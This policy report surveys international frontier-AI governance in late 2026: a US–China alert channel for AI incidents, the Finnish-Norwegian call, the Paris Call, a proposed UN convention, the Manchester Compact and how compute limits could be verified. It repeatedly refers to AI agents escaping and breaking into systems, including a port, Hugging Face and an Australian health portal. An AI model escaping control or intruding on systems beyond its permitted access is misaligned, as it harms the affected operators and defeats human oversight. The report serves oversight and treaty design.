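The governments might limit alerts to incidents that cross a border and affect a port, a bank, a power grid or similar infrastructure, because agents often misbehave in tests and officials would soon stop reading a channel that reported every case. They also need a deadline for sending alerts. A company may take days to work out what its agent did, but a warning that arrives after a week is of little use to Ningbo. The US government can only pass on incidents it knows about, so an international alert system depends on a domestic rule requiring companies to tell their own government quickly, perhaps within a day of suspecting an escape.

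**Contacts.** An American official on duty at 10 p.m. in Washington (11 a.m. in Ningbo in winter) needs the name of a Chinese counterpart who understands the problem and has the authority to act. The Treasury leads the dialogue for the United States, but a finance ministry would not normally handle a break-in at a port. A mismatch like the one in Geneva would do more harm in an emergency than at a conference. UN members already have a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which they discussed at a meeting in July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

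The alert could include when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it is using and how to lock it out, without revealing how the company trained the model. Disclosing the software flaw that the agent used to get in is harder. The port needs to know about it, but until the software's maker fixes it, China's intelligence services could use the same flaw against American computers. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That would work for sharing testing methods, but during a live incident officials may have to choose between keeping a secret and stopping the damage.

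In response to an alert, China would confirm receipt, lock out the agent and avoid treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack while it checked the facts. The United States would make sure the company shut the agent down, then report back by an agreed time. China would want records to support the American account, since a government could pass off an espionage operation as a runaway agent.

Another risk is that one government calls and the other doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular contact and rehearsals might make this less likely, but a government can still refuse a call when it is angry.

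### How far the talks should go

Before the September talks, ThePrint reported that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thought sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important starting point. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. But American officials usually complain that China cannot be trusted with the technology.

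Others hope that the channel will lead to wider limits on frontier AI. Any such limit would need shared definitions and tests, and the dialogue might produce some of both. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a weaker argument for this hope. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they had already been discussing a test ban for years.

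After Shenzhen, however, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the US government shares this view, it has little reason to give up that lead in negotiations.

Supporters of American chip export controls worry instead that China will demand easier access to chips in return for cooperation on safety, or that Washington will relax the controls to keep the talks going. There was little sign of this in the autumn of 2026. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Xi still met Trump, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain relations. The curbs may also limit what the dialogue can achieve,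 since China is unlikely to accept a cap on computing power while the United States is trying to keep it behind.

### Does the channel bypass the UN?

Xi flew straight to Washington in September, although the General Assembly was meeting in New York. SIPRI notes that China emphasizes its support for the UN, and interprets his choice as a strong signal that he values direct talks. The United States rejects UN governance of AI, so a bilateral channel was probably the only kind the two countries could have agreed on that month. A bilateral channel also suits urgent incidents. If an American AI agent gets inside a Chinese port's computer systems, the two governments need to talk within hours, and no UN body could arrange that faster than they could themselves.

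Other countries could benefit if Washington and Beijing publish their definition of an incident and their threshold for an alert. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. One model for extending it is the convention that states adopted after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, which requires a country to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any other country that a nuclear accident may affect. The United States and China are both parties to the convention, and a similar arrangement for AI could include their direct line.

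If they keep the details secret, however, other governments will have to write their own rules, and their people will still get no warning. The channel agreed in September would not have helped Australia after the June breach, because it requires the United States to alert only China.

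## September to December 2026: governments propose a control declaration, a convention and a G20 compact

While the United States and China worked on their incident channel, other governments and the UN Secretary-General put forward five proposals on frontier AI. None had created a legal duty by early December.

| Proposal | Led by | Signatories | Who would supervise | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
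| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Possibly a new international institution | Open to more leaders |
| Paris Call | France | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | National authorities, with independent evaluators | Open to more signatories |
| UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards | Singapore | None yet | Possibly a new international institution | States would have to agree to negotiate |
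| Risk management framework | António Guterres | None yet | "Independent oversight" | Governments have until late November 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | None yet | Independent experts | G20 leaders' summit, November 2027 |

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, was in touch with other leaders about AI before the General Assembly's debate began. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he compared AI companies with the arms industry, arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

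Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published their text on 21 September. Some accounts describe a declaration by 22 countries and others a leaders' statement, but both refer to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Aguirre, who wrote of 22 countries, gave the same date and sponsors. The text has 22 signatures but represents 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20. Stanciuc counted 21 a day later, perhaps because the two Finnish names were counted separately or because another government had joined.

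The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

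No summit declaration from Bletchley to New Delhi had proposed an institution like this, but the leaders ask UN members only to explore it. "Mandatory" is also weaker than it sounds, because it appears in a request to companies. A company can make a test mandatory in its own protocol and change the protocol later, and the leaders did not promise laws to prevent this. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described the text as a call for binding international oversight, but the text does not call for that.

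In the press release, Støre went further than the call itself, saying that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and a request for slower development might have deterred some of them from signing. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc counted. The call put pre-release testing and shared incident reports at step 3 of the five-step scale, group text.

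### The Paris Call

Britain, France and Japan soon signed a similar text. On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The next day the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments, and omitted one company, Sakana AI.

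Because developers signed too, the text could include their commitment to build mechanisms for shutting down any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". That would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, although a shutdown mechanism might not have prevented the breach, because nobody at OpenAI realised in time that a model needed to be shut down.

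Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a downloadable model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

In other respects the Paris Call is weaker than the September text. It replaces mandatory testing with support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it drops the capability thresholds. Its signatories would explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help", rather than explore a new institution. Google and Meta still did not sign, nor did China or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

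### Singapore's framework convention

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". According to Garekar, Balakrishnan was worried about loss of control, about criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and about political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common international legal framework.

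Balakrishnan suggested that AI might need its own institution and gave two models, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU's members agree on technical standards so that networks in different countries can connect, while the IAEA also sends inspectors. Balakrishnan spoke of "setting common technical standards", so he may have meant something closer to the ITU.

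"It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. The day before, he had attributed China's determination to its history, saying that it had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation and did not intend to miss out again.

This argument is about what states will accept, so a halt could still be wise even if they won't agree to one. The same rivalry also hinders Balakrishnan's own proposal, since a convention without the United States and China would cover few frontier developers. But a framework convention would be easier for the two countries to join than a pause, because it would not require them to stop anything immediately.

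### How the ozone and climate conventions gained duties

The ozone treaties are the best example of a framework convention that worked. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not have to cut production of any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals within about a decade, and in 1990 they decided to phase them out.

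The protocol's members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The new limit then binds all of them without further ratification. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. It helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes.

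An AI convention could use the same voting rule to update limits such as the amount of computing power above which a model needs testing. Frontier AI also has few producers, but unlike the old refrigerants, it has no safer replacement, and governments see it as a source of military and economic power.

The climate convention of 1992 had a similar design, but its members added duties much more slowly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for richer countries only. It did not come into force until 2005, the United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. The convention's members have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they need consensus for most decisions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a target but chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it. President Trump has taken the United States out of that agreement twice,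 and in January 2026 he announced that the country would also leave the convention. Global emissions are far higher than they were in 1992.

Even the ozone timetable may be too slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol's first limits took effect in 1989, four years after the Vienna Convention. At the rate of progress the UN Panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would double about seven to twelve times in four years.

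### Guterres's risk management framework

Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks alongside "responsible pacing", and later asked governments to finish the framework within a year. It does not have to be a treaty.

Risk management in a company or public agency means repeatedly listing what could go wrong, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing any risk above that level and checking whether the measures worked. The American standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework of this kind for AI in 2023, so the idea should be familiar to the US government.

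Governments could probably agree on the routine, but they would find it harder to agree on how much risk is acceptable. At Seoul they left that decision to each company, and they planned to settle common thresholds before the Paris summit but did not. If Guterres's framework leaves the decision with companies again, it will add little to the safety policies they already have.

Independent oversight would be a bigger change, because developers now mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to their own policies. Neither the UN's scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue has the power to provide it. The General Assembly could vote to create a new body, but it could not let that body search a company's records without the consent of the country where the company is based. For most frontier developers, that country is the United States, which rejects global governance of AI.

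### The Manchester Compact and the letter behind it

Andy Burnham presented four guardrails to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, concerning human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He relied on a letter dated the day before from the directors of the AI Security Institute, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and they knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more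 capable systems.

The institute tests frontier models, so its directors know more about them than most officials do. Their forecast is still a judgement, and they acknowledged their uncertainty. Their point about safety techniques is easier to support, because they claim only that evidence is missing, and Bengio's international review had reached a similar conclusion in February.

Burnham also told the committee that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers who forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before, though the investigation had not finished. These attacks strengthen the case for better defences and for keeping models away from criminals, but they are not evidence that AI is about to escape human control.

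For now, the compact consists mostly of requests. Burnham asked companies to be open and responsible, and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Those standards would give other governments something more specific to accept or reject than four general principles.

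Britain will need support from governments that have so far signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. Of the 19 countries in the G20, eight have signed one or both: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The other 11 include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia. The European Commission signed the September call. Britain is also working with smaller allies outside the group. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, includes cooperation on international governance.

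Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. A practical reason for this order is that Britain cannot dictate how a developer in California trains its models and might have to rewrite a national law to fit whatever the G20 agreed. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law would reach at least one leading developer. Parliament would also need no other country's consent to require incident reports and independent checks for models sold in Britain.

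The government already proposes similar duties for other industries. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill also covers data centres and managed IT providers, but the Prime Minister's Office does not mention AI developers. A British hospital might therefore have to report an attack by a runaway agent within a day, while the company that built the agent did not have to report it.

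### Are texts without enforcement worth signing?

Campaigners welcomed the new attention but wanted rules that governments could enforce. Besides licences and liability, Aguirre asked every country to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A government can do this without a treaty, though only a large market such as the EU would have much influence over an American developer. CeSIA, the French group that helped launch the red lines campaign, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

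The usual reply is that an agreement has to begin with what states will sign. The ozone treaties support this, since many governments that refused cuts in 1985 accepted them two years later, after joint research and negotiations. The AI summits are evidence against it, because governments had more than two years after Bletchley to add duties to their declaration, but the one they adopted in New Delhi did not mention risk.

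Starting small therefore makes sense only if later texts become stronger, and the evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Between September and November, governments secured the companies' signatures and a promise to build shutdown mechanisms, but dropped mandatory testing, capability thresholds and the plan to explore a new institution. The companies' record is also a reason for caution, because several that had promised in Seoul to halt dangerous work left that promise out of their published policies.

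The Paris Call includes a promise to publish test results in a shared public repository. Outsiders can check whether this happens, but the Call sets no date for it. If the repository is still empty when the G20 leaders meet in November 2027, the campaigners will have the stronger argument.

### The conference on autonomous weapons

A review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November was a more direct test of whether states will open binding talks on any AI matter. It was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, states have used the convention to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. At the conference, they considered what could form the basis of a new instrument on these weapons, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand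 in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*.

Most governments there wanted a treaty. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and hoped to complete negotiations within a year.

But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the overnight talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, attributes the breakdown to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well. The members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may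 carry no legal obligations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding one.

The outcome shows that about a hundred governments are willing to negotiate binding rules on one use of AI, and that a few can block them in a forum that requires consensus. It is an imperfect guide to talks on frontier AI. Armies are unusually reluctant to accept limits on their weapons, and Russia has no leading frontier developer, so its absence could do less damage to an agreement on frontier models. The American refusal is more worrying because that agreement could not work without the United States.

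If a few states block consensus on a weapons treaty, its supporters can still take it to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty came into force the next year, but the United States has never ratified it. Supporters of a convention on frontier AI could use the same procedure to get a text adopted, but this would not force the United States to join.

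### The calendar for 2027

| Date | Event | What governments could decide on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Guterres's successor takes office | Whether to keep pressing for his framework and deadline is up to the new Secretary-General |
| 3–4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Discussion of the UN Panel's findings; its co-chairs also consult on "common understandings" during the year |
| During 2027 | Next AI summit, Geneva, hosted by Switzerland | Whether to bring frontier risks back into a summit declaration |
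| From September | General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact | Whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue |
| November | G20 leaders' summit, hosted by Britain | Whether to adopt the Manchester Compact |
| Late November | End of the year Guterres gave governments | Whether they have agreed on a risk management framework |

The UN Panel also expects to publish its first full report in 2027. Its preliminary report came out five days before the Geneva Dialogue, so delegations had little time to study it. If the full report comes out well before May, governments that want frontier safety in the "common understandings" can cite its findings in the negotiations.

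Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. British officials could seek agreement on individual parts of the compact at earlier G20 meetings, starting with incident reporting, which the signatories of both the September call and the Paris Call already support.

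## Whether a binding agreement could be checked

A treaty on frontier AI, such as the convention Singapore has proposed, would need verification, meaning ways for each country to check that the others comply. Companies' own reports are not enough, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers. How hard verification is depends mostly on what the treaty requires.

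| Rule | What another state would need to establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | That an incident happened and the company kept quiet | Fairly easy if someone outside the company noticed it |
| A model must be tested before release | That testers examined the same model the company released | Moderate |
| No training run may exceed a set size | Where all the large groups of AI chips are, and what they are computing | Hard |
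| Nobody may pursue a given capability | What researchers are trying to achieve, even in small experiments | Very hard |

Victims do not always notice an intruder. Hugging Face noticed the one in its systems in July 2026, but Australia did not notice the one in its health data portal. A reporting rule would therefore work better if companies had to keep records of what their agents did and let a regulator inspect a sample. The alert channel that the United States and China are developing depends on similar records.

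A release is public, so a state can easily ask for proof that the model was tested first. Testers can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's file and check later that the company is running the same file. But a rule requiring tests before release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, like those behind the Hugging Face breach.

Some of the red lines that campaigners proposed in 2025, such as a ban on unauthorised self-improvement, would be the hardest to check. Satellites could not detect two researchers working on a new idea for training models, and the same experiment might make a model cheaper, safer or more dangerous.

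A less ambitious rule would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, with its purpose and the chip time it used. Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic accounting could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

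### How visible is a large training run?

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's law treats a model as frontier AI. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume each one sustains 4 × 10^14.

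- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips

At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost roughly $900 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A site like that needs a large power connection and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

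Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, not test results, but the 29,000-chip site is well above the size they think agencies can probably find. A developer could use a tenth as many chips, but the training run would then take almost three years, and the model might be out of date before it was finished.

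Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a fixed limit. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, the same ability would need fewer and fewer chips:

| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
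| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

After three years, a developer could legally train the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent, at a site that foreign agencies might not find. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, brought about two years' worth of improvement at once.

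Negotiators could lower the limit regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of such proposals, describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit. But each reduction would bring more harmless projects under the treaty and make violations harder to spot. Developers can also improve an existing model with much smaller training runs. So a limit on operations works best as a way for regulators to choose which projects to examine more closely.

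### Which methods are ready?

**Chip registers.** A register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Governments could start with new chips fairly soon, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Finding the chips already in use would take longer. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls, about 15 times as many as the run in the example needs. Regulators are considering technical checks on a chip's location, which would help keep a register accurate. But a register would not show what a chip is used for, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats use as something to verify separately from location and user.

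**Monitoring data centres.** Satellites and heat sensors can already help find large sites, and a state can use them without anyone's permission. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, since companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. Early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other work, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. Researchers still need to test this at scale in working data centres, where an operator might try to disguise the pattern.

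On-site inspections could start as soon as governments agreed to admit inspectors, who can count chips, compare serial numbers and confirm that machines are switched off. They can also examine the cables for signs of training, because training a model across many chips requires much faster connections than running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. However, foreign inspectors may see trade secrets or military work.

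**Hardware that reports its use.** A chip could produce a secure record that shows it followed the rules but doesn't reveal the model or the data. Scher and colleagues expected it to take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Companies would then need several more years to replace existing chips, or perhaps one to two years to modify them.

Adding monitoring devices to existing data centres might be quicker. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and keep all confidential data inside the building. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure nobody bypassed the devices. Another technique is to rerun a small sample of a data centre's declared jobs and check that the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the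 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes doing this in a shared facility whose equipment both sides have verified. The Oxford researchers think checking AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about checking AI in mobile devices, especially weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than 20 verification techniques and groups them into six layers. No single technique has to be perfect, because one layer might catch what another missed. But the work has only just begun. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of AI verification.

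**Whistleblowers.** Governments could pass laws to protect whistleblowers now, since these require no new technology. An employee may know about a secret project that satellites can't detect, and a company may be deterred from starting one if any of hundreds of employees could reveal it. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI research, so some insiders are willing to speak publicly about risk. Exposing a secret military programme takes far more courage, particularly in an authoritarian country, where legal protection may offer little safety.

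The Institute for Progress thinks that if governments agreed on limits today, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. David (in Somerville) (2026) adds in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's review of the field, that better tools would let operators switch those data centres back on. Verification research could therefore make an agreement much cheaper for companies and their customers.

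### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
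|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Operating AI chips with more combined power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The main limit is a hundredth of the limit in the example, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. A run of that size needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, so foreign agencies might well miss it from outside. The draft therefore depends on controlling the chips. Each country would have 120 days to find its chips, move any large groups into declared sites and submit a register, which it would update every 90 days. Someone who secretly used 16 H100s would need about two years to reach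 the main limit.

Better algorithms could weaken these limits, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be the easiest part of the treaty to abuse, because a government could use it to watch scientists it distrusted for other reasons.

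An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. Either country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council would decide by consensus, so each country could block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would still have their own intelligence agencies, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious.

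Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, but many governments reject the idea that a state may attack before a threat is imminent. The threat of force is least credible against the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons.

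Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for this treaty and suggest building up to it in stages. One of their technical assumptions has since weakened. In 2025 they thought existing models could not advance AI research much on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, the Institute for Progress described how Anthropic's models had outperformed people on some AI research tasks. If finished models can do such research, inspectors also have to check what those models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

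### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Many of the draft's provisions come from arms control. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to be stationed outside former missile factories for 13 years, and to weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. The superpowers accepted these intrusions when they deeply distrusted each other, so rivalry alone does not rule out inspections.

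Like nuclear material, AI chips are expensive, few places can make them, and inspectors can count them. But a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software, so occasional visits are not enough. A finished model is also a file that someone can copy to another country. An inspector who catches a violation late may be able to shut down the chips but not recover the model.

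Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare relevant sites, including commercial ones, and to admit international inspectors. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, so the accused country has no veto, whereas council members would have one under the MIRI draft. Yet no member used this right in the convention's first quarter-century. Making an accusation has political consequences for the accuser, who is also embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

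Past agreements also differ in who carries out inspections. Uppsala University (2026) found that states most often inspected each other, though some agreements created a new organisation or used an existing one. *Who Watches?*, a related study by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that international bodies played a disproportionately large role in agreements between adversaries. The Lowy Institute suggests that countries without frontier developers, such as Australia, could contribute inspectors, since they have no such companies to favour. It concedes that China might not trust an American ally.

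### Can imperfect checks sustain an agreement?

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

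Daley expects AI to make this bargaining harder. Access that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets, and better AI tools for analysing inspection data would provide more reassurance but also expose more secrets. If governments restrict access to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspections. Daley also argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to accept limits, however good the checks are.

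In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A, a proposed verified agreement between the United States and China. He thinks its backers have paid too little attention to who would keep the technological lead and who would inspect sites linked to the military. The United States might not accept an agreement that let China catch up, and China would see one that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

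Supporters of verification reply that it only has to make cheating not worth the risk. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project in any given month. A 100-day training run would then have about a 70% chance of being discovered, and cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain from success were more than about 2.3 times the loss from getting caught. Severe sanctions could easily deter cheating for a modest commercial advantage. But if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, it may accept the risk for even a small chance of success. Imperfect checks are therefore better suited to agreements on testing, incidents and moderate limits than to a ban on superintelligence.

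The backers of Plan A are more optimistic. In their account of a July 2026 interview, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. One per cent of the world's AI chips is probably still more than the 29,000 in the example, but a country might tolerate a small secret project if its own declared projects stayed well ahead. This argument holds only while the declared projects continue. Under a complete halt like MIRI's, a secret project would have no competition and would not need to move quickly.

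Daley thinks a different agreement is more plausible. Under it, the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Each could keep developing AI but would be less likely to be surprised by the other. Countries would still need to find undeclared chips, but they would not have to agree on how capable a model is allowed to be.

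Governments can prepare for any of these agreements before they choose one. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to fund prototypes, build a verifiable data centre and use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. The AI policy researcher Tim Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that earthquake sensors had made treaties such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible. That treaty is still not in force even though the sensors work, which suggests that such preparation alone will not bring a treaty into force.
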